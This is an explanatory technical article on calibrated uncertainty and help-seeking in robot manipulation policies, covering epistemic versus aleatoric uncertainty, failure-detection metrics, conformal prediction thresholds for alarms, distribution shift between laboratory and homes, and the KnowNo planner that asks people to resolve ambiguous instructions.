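# Calibrated uncertainty and help-seeking in robot manipulation policies

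## What it means for a robot policy to be uncertain

A robot manipulation policy is a learned program that turns what the robot senses, and any instruction a person gives it, into actions. Engineers usually train a policy by having it imitate demonstrations. Such a policy always outputs some action, even in a kitchen unlike any in its demonstrations or after a cup has slipped out of the gripper, and usually nothing in the output marks these situations as different. Work on calibrated uncertainty and help-seeking tries to add an estimate of how likely the current attempt is to fail and a rule for when the robot should stop or call a person. The estimate is calibrated if it matches how often such attempts actually fail. Researchers mostly set these rules in laboratories and simulators, but a household robot has to rely on them in homes.

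A robot policy can face an ambiguous instruction, an unfamiliar scene or a failed movement. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical case of the first. A person tells a robot to "place the bowl in the microwave" when a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter. The instruction doesn't settle which bowl the person means, and the metal one could damage the microwave or start a fire. With only the plastic bowl there, the instruction would be clear, but the scene would be unfamiliar if the microwave door dropped downward like an oven's and no demonstration had shown this. Even if the robot has handled the same bowl and microwave many times, its movement can fail, for example when the gripper closes a centimetre to the side of the rim. *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026), a study of how manipulation policies cope with their own mistakes, records an almost identical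 failure, in which a robot missed its grasp on a black bowl and carried the empty gripper along the planned path to the plate.

### Planners and visuomotor policies

Two kinds of system come up again and again in this field, and they are uncertain about different things.

In the bowl example, a large language model does the planning. Given the instruction and a list of the objects in view, it writes four candidate next steps, such as "put plastic bowl in microwave". The software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then answers a multiple-choice question over these options, and the probability it puts on each letter is that option's score. A separate low-level module carries out the chosen step, so the scores apply only to the choice of step and not to whether the gripper will close on the rim.

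A visuomotor policy turns camera images directly into movement. It produces a short sequence of future actions at once, called an action chunk. The robot executes only the first few actions in the chunk, then takes a new image and plans again. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* (Keller, Bloße and colleagues, 2026) studies SmolVLA, a small policy that outputs 50 actions at a time, each a set of seven numbers.

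The names for visuomotor policies overlap. "Diffusion" and "flow matching" are ways of generating a chunk of actions, while a "vision-language-action model", or VLA, is a policy that builds on a pretrained model of images and text and takes an instruction in ordinary language. Many current VLAs generate their chunks by flow matching. Others, such as OpenVLA, pick each part of an action from a fixed vocabulary of tokens, the way a language model picks words, and so attach a probability to every choice. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, average those probabilities to get a confidence for the whole task. Huang, Gu and colleagues (2026) point out in *VLAConf* that flow-matching policies do not naturally provide token probabilities, so their confidence has to come from another source.

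### Why the same image can lead to different actions

Diffusion and flow-matching policies build a chunk out of noise. The policy fills the chunk with random numbers. A neural network looks at this half-finished chunk together with the camera image and returns a small correction for every number, the policy applies the corrections, and the cycle repeats. SmolVLA needs ten rounds. For flow matching, one round is

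x_new = x + δ · v(x, o)

where x is the half-finished chunk, o is what the robot senses, v is the correction that the network has learned to give, and δ is the size of the step. After the first draw of random numbers nothing else is random, so the draw decides where the chunk ends up. With two bowls on the counter, one draw ends in a reach to the left, and the next draw, from an identical image, ends in a reach to the right.

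Generative policies sample actions from noise so that they can reproduce the different ways people demonstrate a task, instead of averaging them and, for example, reaching between two bowls when people reached for one or the other. The spread among the samples is therefore a poor measure of uncertainty. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) note that a robot may correctly pick up any of three objects first, or grasp from the side or from above. Instead of measuring spread, they check whether the sampled actions form a few tight clusters or scatter widely, a difference that entropy captures and variance does not.

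### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

Statisticians divide uncertainty by what would reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing training data, and more relevant demonstrations shrink it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity or randomness in the task itself, and more demonstrations leave it where it is. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) writes the split for an action a, given what the robot senses, as follows:

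Var(a) = E_θ[Var(a | θ)] + Var_θ[E(a | θ)]

Here θ is one of the versions of the policy that would fit the demonstrations. The aleatoric part is the spread of actions within each version, averaged over the versions, and the epistemic part is the spread between the versions' average actions.

An example shows why it matters whether variance is aleatoric or epistemic. Suppose two copies of a policy are trained on the same data, and each reach is scored −1 for the left bowl and +1 for the right. If each copy goes left half the time and right half the time, each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The total variance is 1, and all of it is aleatoric, because both copies have learned that either bowl will do. If instead one copy always goes left and the other always goes right, neither varies on its own, but their means are −1 and +1. The total variance is again 1, but now all of it is epistemic,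 because the data didn't determine which bowl to choose and each copy settled on one by chance. Someone who sampled only one of these copies a thousand times would see a thousand identical reaches and miss the uncertainty.

*Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (Römer, Seeliger and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea with entropy in place of variance. It subtracts the average entropy of the individual models from the total entropy of the prediction, and the difference measures how far the models disagree.

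A robot can sometimes reduce aleatoric uncertainty by asking a question, even though it is often called "irreducible". No number of extra demonstrations will reveal which of two identical plastic bowls a person has in mind, but one question will. When the choice is between a plastic bowl and a metal one for the microwave, the uncertainty is only partly aleatoric, because a system that knows enough about microwaves could rule out the metal bowl without asking.

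### Unfamiliar is not the same as failing

A novelty score measures how far an observation lies from the training data. A rollout, meaning one complete attempt at the task, fails if it ends without the task done. A policy can succeed on unfamiliar observations and fail on familiar ones, so novelty is an imperfect stand-in for failure. Its advantage is that measuring it requires no examples of failed rollouts, which are difficult and sometimes dangerous to collect.

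Robots can succeed in unfamiliar scenes. *Direct Action-Manifold Modeling for Efficient and Robust Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) tested a two-armed robot under changed lighting, in clutter and with new objects, and the robot succeeded in 286 of 459 trials without retraining. A monitor that called a person at every unfamiliar scene would have interrupted all 286 successful trials.

Robots also fail in familiar conditions. Keller and colleagues trained policies on ten tasks in LIBERO, a widely used simulator of household manipulation, and the policies failed about one run in five on those same tasks with nothing altered. In another of their experiments, with a policy trained on some demonstrations of every task, about 44% of the variation in success came from differences between repeat runs from an identical starting position. A novelty score computed only from the starting image cannot predict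 that part, because the image is the same each time. Mild noise on the camera images raised the novelty score at the wrist camera but did not measurably reduce success. Some changes to the scene reduced success by about 40 percentage points, although the best novelty score they tested detected those changes only moderately well.

In their 2025 paper on runtime failure prediction, Römer and colleagues sort rollouts into four groups by whether the robot succeeded and whether the scene was familiar. The useful comparison is between successes in unfamiliar scenes and failures in familiar ones. If an uncertainty score is higher for the successes, it is measuring unfamiliarity, and a person on call would soon learn to ignore it.

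### Calibration and discrimination

A user wants to know how likely the robot is to succeed. Huang and colleagues define task-success confidence as the probability that the current rollout will eventually succeed, given the instruction and everything observed so far. This confidence is therefore available before the robot moves and changes as it works. It is calibrated if stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that 80% of the runs with a confidence of 80% succeed. Discrimination is a separate property that describes how well a score separates failing runs from successful ones by rank, whatever its numerical values.

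Suppose five of ten rollouts succeed, and a confidence score gives 0.9 to each success and 0.8 to each failure. The score ranks the rollouts perfectly, but its probabilities are badly wrong, because every rollout given an 80% chance of success failed. A robot with the sensible rule of calling a person when the chance of success drops below 70% would not call anyone in any of these rollouts.

The standard metrics pick up different parts of this.

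- AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failing run gets a worse score than a randomly chosen successful one, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking; here it is 1.
- Expected calibration error sorts runs into groups by confidence, takes the gap in each group between average confidence and actual success rate, and averages the gaps; here it is 0.45.
- The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0; here it is 0.325.
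- The false-alarm rate is the share of successful rollouts in which a failure detector, a monitor that turns a score into an alarm, goes off.
- Detection time is how far into a rollout the alarm comes, usually as a fraction of the longest time the task allows.

Giving all ten runs a score of 0.5 would produce a calibration error of zero and a Brier score of 0.25, both better than the perfect ranker's, but it would not help decide which run to interrupt. Good calibration therefore doesn't guarantee good ranking, or the reverse. Zollo and Zemel found the same conflict in simulation. When they averaged a policy's confidence over all the steps so far, failed runs separated more clearly from successful ones and the Brier score improved, but expected calibration error generally got worse. Near the end of a task, even the runs with the lowest averaged confidence had high averages, yet almost none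 of them succeeded.

Poor calibration is often easy to repair with labelled data. One common method, Platt scaling, fits an S-shaped curve from raw score to probability on a set of runs with known outcomes, without changing the ranking. But the curve, like an alarm threshold, is fitted to the conditions of those runs. In the ten rollouts, an alarm that goes off below 0.85 catches every failure with no false alarms. If the robot then moves to a dimmer kitchen where every score falls by 0.1, the successes score 0.8 and the failures 0.7, so the alarm goes off in all ten runs. If every score rose by 0.1 instead, it would never go off. AUROC is still 1 in both kitchens, so a study that reported only AUROC would miss the problem. Conformal prediction, which sets a threshold from held-out examples to bound an error rate, also needs the new cases to resemble the held-out ones.

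Checking calibration on the spot is also hard because it takes many runs. Zollo and Zemel used 500 simulated runs for each set of tasks and split them into 12 groups, which left about 42 runs to estimate each success rate. They used simulation because collecting enough runs on a real robot would have been impractical. People won't watch a new household robot attempt the dishes 500 times before trusting its confidence.

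Accuracy and detection time can each mislead when reported alone. A detector that waits until the last moment can be very accurate because the failure is obvious by then, and one that sounds an alarm at the first step of every run has a perfect detection time. Römer and colleagues (2025) therefore report both and propose a combined measure that gives a correct alarm more credit the earlier it comes. They compute detection time only over the failures the detector caught, so a detector can have a low detection time even if it misses many failures.

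### What an uncertain robot can do

Four responses are open to it: stop, try again, ask a question, or hand over control.

Stopping is the simplest response to uncertainty, but its value depends on when the robot stops. Zollo and Zemel sketch a rule for a robot putting a wine bottle on a rack. The robot halts if its confidence is unusually low for that stage of the task and its gripper is near or touching an object. In one run, the rule would have halted the robot before it reached the bottle and knocked it over. In another, confidence fell below the threshold during a grasp that succeeded. They offer the rule as an illustration and have not tested it as a working policy.

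When a policy fails because of a slip, a second attempt has a real chance of succeeding if repeat runs from the same start often end differently. Retrying does little when the policy can't handle the situation it is in. For example, the policy that Keller and colleagues tested failed in every run with its wrist camera blacked out. A robot also has to detect that its first attempt missed before it can retry, and the robot with the empty gripper had no such check.

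Asking a person is a good way to handle an ambiguous instruction. In Ren and colleagues' system, the robot shows the person the steps it cannot choose between, and the person picks one, suggests a step that isn't listed, or stops the robot.

Handing over control is for cases where the robot cannot do the task even when it is clear what the person wants. *EQC* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) lets an expert take over once a warning score has stayed above its threshold for several planning steps in a row, and adds the expert's recovery to the training data. In one of its garment-folding experiments, the expert was a software agent that ran on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and had practiced on the physical robot.

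A robot needs more than one number to choose among these responses, because a low confidence score could come from a vague instruction, an unfamiliar microwave or a missed grasp. Keller and colleagues compute separate novelty scores for the camera images, the instruction and the robot's joint and gripper readings. They suggest that a robot could use these scores to make a specific request, such as asking someone to check the wrist camera or reword the instruction, but they have not yet tested this with people.

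## Theory: what conformal prediction guarantees a robot

Conformal prediction usually sets a failure detector's alarm threshold from held-out successful rollouts, which bounds the false-alarm rate. The bound holds for any score, good or bad, and assumes nothing about how the scores are distributed. It does require new rollouts to resemble the held-out ones, a condition that usually fails when a robot moves into a new home.

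### A threshold from successful rollouts

Suppose a monitor gives the robot's behaviour a nonconformity score several times a second, with higher scores for behaviour that looks less like a normal success. An engineer who wants alarms in at most a share α of successful rollouts can set the threshold using split conformal prediction, so called because it keeps the calibration examples separate from the training data.

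1. Run the policy until it has succeeded n times, in rollouts that the monitor did not train on.
2. Reduce each of these rollouts to one number, the highest score it reached.
3. Sort the n numbers from smallest to largest and take the one in position k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.

The robot then raises an alarm whenever its score goes above this number.

The second step, keeping only each rollout's highest score, avoids a problem with robot data. Scores a fraction of a second apart are strongly correlated, so shuffling them would change their pattern. Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, point out that with one number per rollout, only whole rollouts need to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the rollouts is equally likely. The highest score is enough to determine whether a rollout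 sets off the alarm, because the alarm goes off at some point exactly when that score is above the threshold.

To see why the false-alarm rate is at most α, add the maximum from one new successful rollout to the n old ones. If the n+1 rollouts are exchangeable and no two numbers are equal, the new number is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to n+1. It sets off the alarm only if it is larger than the k-th smallest old number, which means it has rank k+1 or higher. There are n+1−k such ranks, so

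P(alarm | success) = (n+1−k)/(n+1) = 1 − k/(n+1) ≤ α

The last step holds because k is at least (n+1)(1−α). Ties only lower the probability, since a score equal to the threshold raises no alarm.

With n = 19 and α = 0.05, k is 20 × 0.95 = 19, so the threshold is the largest of the 19 numbers. The new rollout's number has a one in twenty chance of exceeding all of them. With only 18 successes, 19 × 0.95 = 18.05 rounds up to 19, a position that doesn't exist, so the only way to keep the guarantee is never to raise an alarm. With 39 successes, the threshold is the second-largest number. A 1% guarantee needs at least 99 successes.

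Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, used this smallest case, with 19 successful rollouts for each of four surgery-like tasks. Their wrist-camera monitor raised false alarms in 2 of 80 new successes, and their fixed-camera monitor raised none. Each camera has its own threshold, so the 5% applies to each camera separately. A robot that stopped when either monitor raised an alarm could have a false-alarm rate of up to 10%, although here the combined rate was still 2 in 80. The paper also shows how easily the old and new rollouts can differ. In successful policy rollouts, the median of the highest scores was 2.2% to 8.4% lower than in a human operator's demonstrations of the same tasks, so thresholds set from the demonstrations would probably have been a little too high.

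### Thresholds that change during a rollout

A constant threshold works poorly when the normal score changes during a task. Suppose the score is usually near 2 while the arm reaches for a cup and near 8 once the gripper touches it. A constant threshold must be above the normal contact scores, at 9.5 for instance, so it would not flag a score of 6 during the reach, even though that is three times the normal value.

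Functional conformal prediction replaces the constant with a curve. Diquigiovanni, Fontana and Vantini (2021), in *The Importance of Being a Band*, developed it for data in which each observation is a whole curve, and proved that it works with a finite number of curves. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, adapted it to robot monitors. The engineer divides the successful rollouts into two groups, A and B. Group A supplies the mean score at each moment, μ_t, and a function s(t) that sets how the width of the band varies over time. For each rollout in group B, the engineer finds the largest amount by which its score S_t rose above the mean:

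D = max over t of (S_t − μ_t)/s(t)

The number h is then the value in position ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ among the sorted D values, with n now counting only group B, and the threshold at time t is

η_t = μ_t + h · s(t)

A new rollout crosses this curve at some moment if and only if its D exceeds h. With group A fixed, the rollouts in group B and the new one are still exchangeable, so the same argument about ranks applies. In the cup example, a band 1.5 above the mean puts the threshold at 3.5 during the reach and 9.5 during contact, so the score of 6 during the reach now raises an alarm.

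The direction of the subtraction matters when implementing this. The formula in Xu and colleagues' appendix has μ_t − S_t, probably a misprint, which would measure how far scores fall below the mean. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret, 2026) takes the absolute difference, which is safe but can make the band wider than necessary. For s(t), both papers consider a constant, which gives a band of even width, and a version that widens the band when the successful rollouts in group A differ most from their mean.

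The band needs extra data: at α = 0.05, group B alone requires 19 rollouts. Its threshold also depends on elapsed time, so a robot that reaches more slowly than usual may still be reaching, with a low score, when the threshold rises for contact, or may touch the cup after the threshold has fallen. If a rollout outlasts the calibration rollouts, Rolland and colleagues hold the last value of the band, and the proof does not cover that stretch. The band isn't always better in practice. On the surgical tasks, a band in the style of Xu and colleagues caught 87.5% of failures through the wrist camera with no false alarms, while the constant threshold caught 95.6% with false alarms in 2.5% of successes.

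Small departures from the recipe can matter when there are few rollouts. Rolland and colleagues use the plain (1−α) quantile of the calibration values instead of position ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉. They warn that with a few tens of demonstrations the difference is "not negligible" and that the stated level is only indicative. With 20 rollouts and α = 0.05, the plain quantile is the 19th value, which a new success exceeds with probability 2/21, or 9.5%. The correct choice is the 20th value, which gives 4.8%. Their headline results also average over values of α from 0.80 to 0.95 and count each time step separately. At these levels, the band allows an alarm at some point in most successful rollouts, so the results do not describe a robot that stops at the first alarm. Ward and colleagues compute thresholds on 32 random halves of their held-out rollouts and average them. This makes the threshold depend less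 on any one split, but the average is not a value at a known rank, so the exact proof doesn't apply.

### One calibration set can be unlucky

The 5% false-alarm rate in the proof is an average over the random choice of both the calibration rollouts and the new rollout. An engineer normally collects one calibration set and uses its threshold for months, so the false-alarm rate of that particular threshold matters more, and it can be higher or lower than 5%.

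With 19 calibration rollouts, the true false-alarm rate can be much higher than its 5% average. The threshold is the largest of the 19 scores, so the rate exceeds 10% only if none of the 19 is among the highest-scoring 10% of successful rollouts. The probability of this is 0.9^19, or about 13.5%. By the same calculation, there is a 5% chance that correctly following the procedure produces a threshold that interrupts more than 14.6% of successes.

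The general rule uses the same kind of counting. Let v be (N+1)α rounded down, where N is the number of calibration rollouts. The threshold's false-alarm rate is above some value x only if fewer than v of the N rollouts came from the most extreme share x of successes. If the scores have no ties, the share of successes without an alarm, called coverage, therefore has a Beta distribution with parameters N+1−v and v. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the distribution of the scores doesn't matter because the method uses only their ranks, so they can be treated as uniform random numbers. Statisticians already knew the result from older work on tolerance regions, which *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012) traces back to 1947.

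Ren and colleagues use this distribution to calibrate their language-model planner, with N = 400 and δ = 0.01, where δ is the accepted chance of drawing an unlucky calibration set. For an alarm threshold with α = 0.05, the same N gives v = ⌊401 × 0.05⌋ = 20. The 1% quantile of the Beta distribution with parameters 381 and 20 is about 0.922, so the engineer can be 99% sure that the false-alarm rate is below about 7.8%, although its average over all possible calibration sets is 5%. To be 99% sure of staying below 5%, the engineer has to lower v to 11. The threshold is then the 390th smallest of the 400 scores, and the average false-alarm rate falls to about 2.7%. The higher threshold also misses more failures.

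### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee above covers only successful rollouts, so it puts no limit on how many failures a monitor misses. Even a monitor that used a random number as its score would satisfy it, raising an alarm in 5% of successes and 5% of failures. How many failures a monitor catches depends on whether its score rises when something goes wrong, which only an experiment can show.

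An engineer could also calibrate the alarm on failures instead of successes. With 19 failed rollouts, the engineer would take the maximum score from each and set the alarm to go off at the smallest of these. The alarm would then miss a new failure of the same kind with a probability of at most 5%. This method doesn't limit the number of false alarms, and requiring new failures to be of the same kind is a strong assumption, since 19 dropped cups provide no information about a jammed drawer.

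Most alarms can be false even when the false-alarm rate is low. Suppose a robot makes 1,000 attempts, 5% of them fail, and the monitor catches 70% of the failures with a false-alarm rate of 5%. The monitor catches 35 of the 50 failures and interrupts about 48 of the 950 successes, so about 42% of its alarms are real.

The proportion of alarms that are real depends on how often the policy fails, even if the monitor stays the same. If the policy failed in 20% of its attempts, 140 of 180 alarms (78%) would be real. If it failed in 1%, 7 of about 56 (12%) would be. A better policy therefore makes each alarm less likely to be real unless the engineer also lowers α, but with a lower α the monitor needs more calibration data and misses more failures. At a 5% false-alarm rate, a home robot that completes 20 tasks a day would call someone without a reason about once a day.

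### Why a new home breaks the argument

The proof requires the new rollout to be exchangeable with the calibration rollouts. If the calibration rollouts all took place in one laboratory kitchen, they share its lamps, worktop, cups and camera positions. A rollout in someone's home shares none of these, so scores there may be noticeably different from the start. Ward and colleagues name several other changes that can shift the scores after deployment, including operator behaviour, hardware wear and sensor drift, so a threshold that was right for a home can also become wrong over time.

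A shift in the scores, as in the dimmer kitchen example, can make the alarm go off in every run or in none. Xu and colleagues saw too many alarms on physical robots, where thresholds from the original setting sometimes flagged most rollouts after the setting changed. An alarm that never goes off is harder to notice, because the household has no reason to suspect the threshold.

Pooling calibration rollouts from many homes doesn't solve this. Suppose a company collects 50 successful rollouts in each of 20 homes, and every rollout in one home has a higher maximum score than any rollout in the others, perhaps because of a glossy black worktop. With α = 0.05, the threshold is the 951st lowest of the 1,000 maximum scores. The other 19 homes account for the lowest 950, so the threshold is the lowest score from the unusual home, and 49 of the 50 successes there lie above it. The false-alarm rate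 across all homes is 4.9%, within the guaranteed 5%, even though the robot stops almost every time in one of them.

Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas (2018), in *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models*, describe the same problem in medical records with several measurements per patient. Measurements from one patient resemble each other, so a new patient's measurements are not exchangeable with the pooled ones. Ideally, a method would limit the error rate within every group, but *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (2023) describes this as a much more challenging problem when the method may assume nothing about the data.

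### Using the home as the unit

One solution is to treat homes as the exchangeable units. If the company samples H homes from the same distribution as its future customers' homes, the same rank argument applies to one number per home, such as the highest score in the first 50 successful rollouts there. Then, in a new home, the chance of any false alarm in the first 50 successes is guaranteed to be at most α.

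The threshold exists only if ⌈(H+1)(1−α)⌉ is no larger than H, which works out as

H ≥ 1/α − 1

A guarantee at α = 0.05 requires at least 19 homes, however many rollouts each home supplies. A company with 5,000 rollouts from five homes has only five calibration scores, one per home, and the best guarantee they allow is α = 1/6, about 17%. With 19 homes, there is a 13.5% chance of drawing a calibration set for which more than one new home in ten will have a false alarm during its first 50 successes.

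The drawback is a high threshold. With 19 homes, the threshold is the highest score seen in any of them, so the home with the glossy worktop sets it for every home, and the monitor may miss failures elsewhere. A less strict version uses the score that 95% of a home's successful rollouts stay below. In a new home, the false-alarm rate would then be at most 5% with a probability of at least 95%, provided there are enough rollouts per home to estimate that score well. Both versions need the calibration homes to resemble later ones, and 19 flats belonging to the company's engineers would be a poor sample of its customers' homes.

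Some statistical methods have weaker requirements and give weaker guarantees. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* describes hierarchical conformal prediction, which gives each home an equal total weight, split among its rollouts, and reserves the same weight for the new home. With 39 homes and 10 rollouts in each, every rollout has a weight of 1/400, and the threshold at α = 0.05 can leave 10 rollouts above it, all of which could come from the same home. The method bounds the false-alarm rate for one new rollout in one new home, averaged over homes. This accounts for the similarity between rollouts in the same home, but the average can still hide a home with an unusually high rate. For data with repeated observations, the same paper also bounds a second moment, the average of the squared error rates, which is higher when errors are uneven. The average false-alarm rate is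 5% both when one home in 20 has a rate of 100% and the rest have none, and when every home has a rate of 5%, but the average squared rate is 0.05 in the first case and 0.0025 in the second.

One method from Dunn and colleagues pools the distributions of the groups, and its guarantee holds only approximately, for large samples. Another repeatedly draws subsamples and keeps an exact guarantee, and they recommend it to anyone who needs one.

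Data from the new home can help. *Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios* (Duchi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) uses a little information from the new environment to rescale its prediction sets, which made them smaller on data from neurochemical sensing and species classification. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) covers the case where a few observations from the new group are already available, and their number can differ from the number in earlier groups. None of these four papers is about robots, but for a robot these observations would be its first few supervised tasks after delivery.

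The most direct approach is to calibrate only in the new home. Xu and colleagues do the laboratory equivalent by recomputing the band from successful rollouts in each changed setting. A household would have to watch at least 19 successes for every task that has its own threshold, or 190 for ten tasks, before the guarantee applied. Xu and colleagues also found that the robot's successes in changed settings were often slow or jittery, and suggest that some should perhaps count as failures. A monitor whose threshold is set from such rollouts would accept similarly poor execution.

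### Weighting the calibration rollouts

Another repair keeps the laboratory rollouts but counts some of them more than others. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* traces this extension of conformal prediction to work by Tibshirani and colleagues in 2019. It applies to covariate shift, in which the mix of situations changes but the robot's scores in each situation do not. Each calibration rollout gets a weight, the likelihood ratio

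w(x) = (probability of situation x in the home) / (probability of situation x in the laboratory)

The new rollout also gets a weight, which is placed on a score of infinity because its real score is not yet known. The threshold is the smallest score with at least 1−α of the total weight at or below it.

Suppose 90 of 100 laboratory successes took place in bright light and 10 in dim light, but the home is dim 80% of the time. Each bright rollout has a weight of 0.2/0.9, about 0.22, and each dim one has a weight of 0.8/0.1 = 8. The 100 rollouts have a total weight of 100. A new dim rollout adds 8, so its share is 8/108, or 7.4%. That is more than 5%, so no finite threshold gives a 5% guarantee for this rollout. The 100 successes are not enough because only the 10 dim ones carry much information about it.

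The method requires the likelihood ratio, which is much harder to estimate for a stream of camera images than when the only difference is light or dark. Estimating it would take at least unlabeled images from the home. Every situation in the home must also have had some chance of occurring in the laboratory. If the home has a kind of drawer that could never have appeared in the laboratory, the ratio's denominator is zero and weighting cannot help. Finally, the distribution of scores for a given situation must be the same in both places, and worn grippers or a knocked camera would change it.

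### Adjusting the threshold from feedback

Online methods give up on the idea that old and new data resemble each other, and correct themselves after each mistake. Adaptive conformal inference does this for prediction sets, ranges or lists of answers that should contain the truth at a chosen rate. When a set misses the truth, the next sets become larger, and when it doesn't, they shrink slightly. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, apply a similar update directly to decisions. A number λ controls how boldly the system acts, and after each decision it changes by

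λ_new = λ + η(ε − ℓ)

where ε is the acceptable average loss, ℓ is the loss just observed, between 0 and 1, and η is the step size.

λ could set how readily a household robot acts alone, with every task going to a person when λ is 0 or lower. The loss could be 1 when the robot acts alone and fails, and 0 otherwise. With ε = 0.05 and η = 0.1, each such failure lowers λ by 0.095 and every other task raises it by 0.005, so it takes 19 other tasks to make up for one failure.

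The proof is short. Adding up the updates over t tasks and rearranging gives

average loss = ε + (λ_1 − λ_(t+1))/(η t)

The average loss can be well above ε only if λ has fallen a long way. But λ can't fall far below a safe setting, because losses there are small and the update raises it again. The last term therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/t, even if an adversary chooses the data. If λ starts at 0.5 in the example, the theorem bounds the average loss by 5% plus 6/t, which is 11% after 100 tasks and 6% after 600. At ten tasks a day, 600 tasks take two months.

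Adjusting the threshold online needs two things that a fixed threshold does not. First, there must be a safe setting to retreat to, which is easy if a person is always available to take over and hard if the robot is alone with a pan on the stove. Lekeufack and colleagues allow the retreat to take several steps, since even a very cautious robot may not be able to change course at once. Second, someone must observe the loss after every decision. Failures when the robot acts alone can be observed if someone reports them, but false alarms cannot, because once the robot has stopped, nobody knows whether it would have succeeded. To control its false-alarm rate online, the robot would sometimes have to carry on through an alarm to see whether the alarm was false.

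Lekeufack and colleagues tested their controller only in simulations. In one, it adjusted the speed of a conveyor belt under a robot that picks objects from it, and in another, it steered a robot through recorded pedestrian traffic. The second robot avoided collisions when the step size η was large enough for it to react quickly to people nearby, and collided when η was too small. The long-run bound does not capture this effect.

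The bound also allows failures to cluster. A robot could fail on every task during its first few days in a home and still have an acceptable average by the end of the year. And because every task without a failure raises λ, a robot that fails less often than ε becomes bolder until it fails more often or cannot become any bolder. If a household sets ε at 5%, the update rule therefore tends to push a lower failure rate up toward 5%.

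## Trials in which language-model planners ask a person to choose

A conformal threshold can determine when an alarm goes off, and it can also determine which possible steps a robot should still consider. The robot then asks a person whenever more than one step is left. Ren and colleagues used this method in KnowNo, the planner in the microwave example. Several later planners build on KnowNo.

### From an instruction to a question

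KnowNo has a language model write plans as multiple-choice options and scores each option by the probability of its letter. The probability of a plan's full text is the product of the probabilities of its words, so scoring the text instead would rank long plans below short ones, however good they are. A few worked examples from other scenes show the model how to write its four options. The software adds a fifth, "an option not listed here", and shuffles them all before the model scores them, because an option's position in the list may affect its score. It then keeps every option whose probability is at or above a threshold. If one option is left, the robot carries it out. If several are left, the robot asks the person to choose, often with a reworded question such as "Do you like peanut butter or not?"

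Suppose the threshold is 0.15, and the model gives 0.50 to the plastic bowl, 0.35 to the metal bowl and 0.05 to each of the other three options. Both bowls stay in the set, so the robot asks. If the model had given the plastic bowl 0.90, no other option could have reached 0.15, and the robot would have started moving.

The threshold comes from 400 example scenarios in which a person has marked the correct option. For a target of 85%, the usual conformal rule sets it at the 60th lowest of the 400 probabilities the model gave to correct options. The correct option in a new scenario then falls below the threshold at most 15% of the time. Ren and colleagues set it slightly lower to guard against an unrepresentative calibration set. Labelling the 400 examples took about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for multi-step tasks.

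The task fails only when the set omits the correct option, so the threshold that limits these omissions also limits failures. If the set contains only the correct option, the robot carries it out without asking. If the set also contains other options, the person picks the correct one. If the only option left is wrong, the robot acts on it without asking.

Ren and colleagues also calibrated the probabilities of whole sentences, to check whether the multiple-choice format mattered. They compared the two methods at the same target on instructions with vague numbers, such as "put some blocks in the green bowl". Using sentence probabilities, the robot kept about four of the five options on average and asked for help every time. Using the probabilities of the single letters that label the options, it kept about two and asked in 79% of tasks.

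### Calibrating a whole sequence

Sorting three objects takes several decisions, and each one changes what the robot sees next, so the steps within a task are not exchangeable. Calibrating each step separately can leave the whole task with a much lower success rate. If three independent steps are each right 75% of the time, all three are right only 42% of the time.

KnowNo treats the whole task as one example, just as a failure detector can reduce a rollout to its highest score. The score of a sequence is the lowest probability that the model gave to the correct option at any step:

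score = min over t of f(x_t, y_t)

Here x_t is the text description at step t, y_t is the correct option and f is the probability the model gave it. If the correct options in a three-step task received 0.6, 0.2 and 0.9, the score is 0.2. The engineer computes this score for each of the 400 calibration tasks and uses the scores to set the threshold.

During a new task the robot cannot see later steps, so it cannot compute the score in advance. Instead, it applies the same threshold at each step and keeps the options that reach it. The lowest of several numbers reaches a threshold exactly when all of them do, so the correct sequence passes the step-by-step test exactly when it would pass a test of the whole sequence. The 75% therefore applies to the complete task.

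The calibration sequences assume that every earlier step was correct. A wrong step could take the robot into situations unlike any in those sequences, but the task already counts as a failure by then, so the bound still holds. Longer tasks require more questions because the lowest of ten probabilities is usually lower than the lowest of three, and a lower threshold keeps more options.

Calibration is more complicated when a task has several right answers. If someone asks for a soda, for example, either a Coke or a Sprite may be acceptable. KnowNo calibrates on the acceptable option that the model rated highest. It then lists the options left in its prediction set in order of probability and asks the person to choose the highest acceptable one. If the person prefers the second acceptable option and picks it during a task with several steps, the robot follows a sequence that the proof does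 not cover.

### On a table and in an office kitchen

In simulation, Ren and colleagues asked a robot arm to move coloured blocks and bowls, using instructions with ambiguous names, numbers or positions. They set a target success rate of 85% and ran 200 trials for each method and type of ambiguity. KnowNo came closest to the target overall. Its main competitor, Simple Set, uses the model's raw probabilities and adds options from most to least likely until their combined probability exceeds a chosen level. At some success rates, KnowNo needed up to 24% less help than Simple Set.

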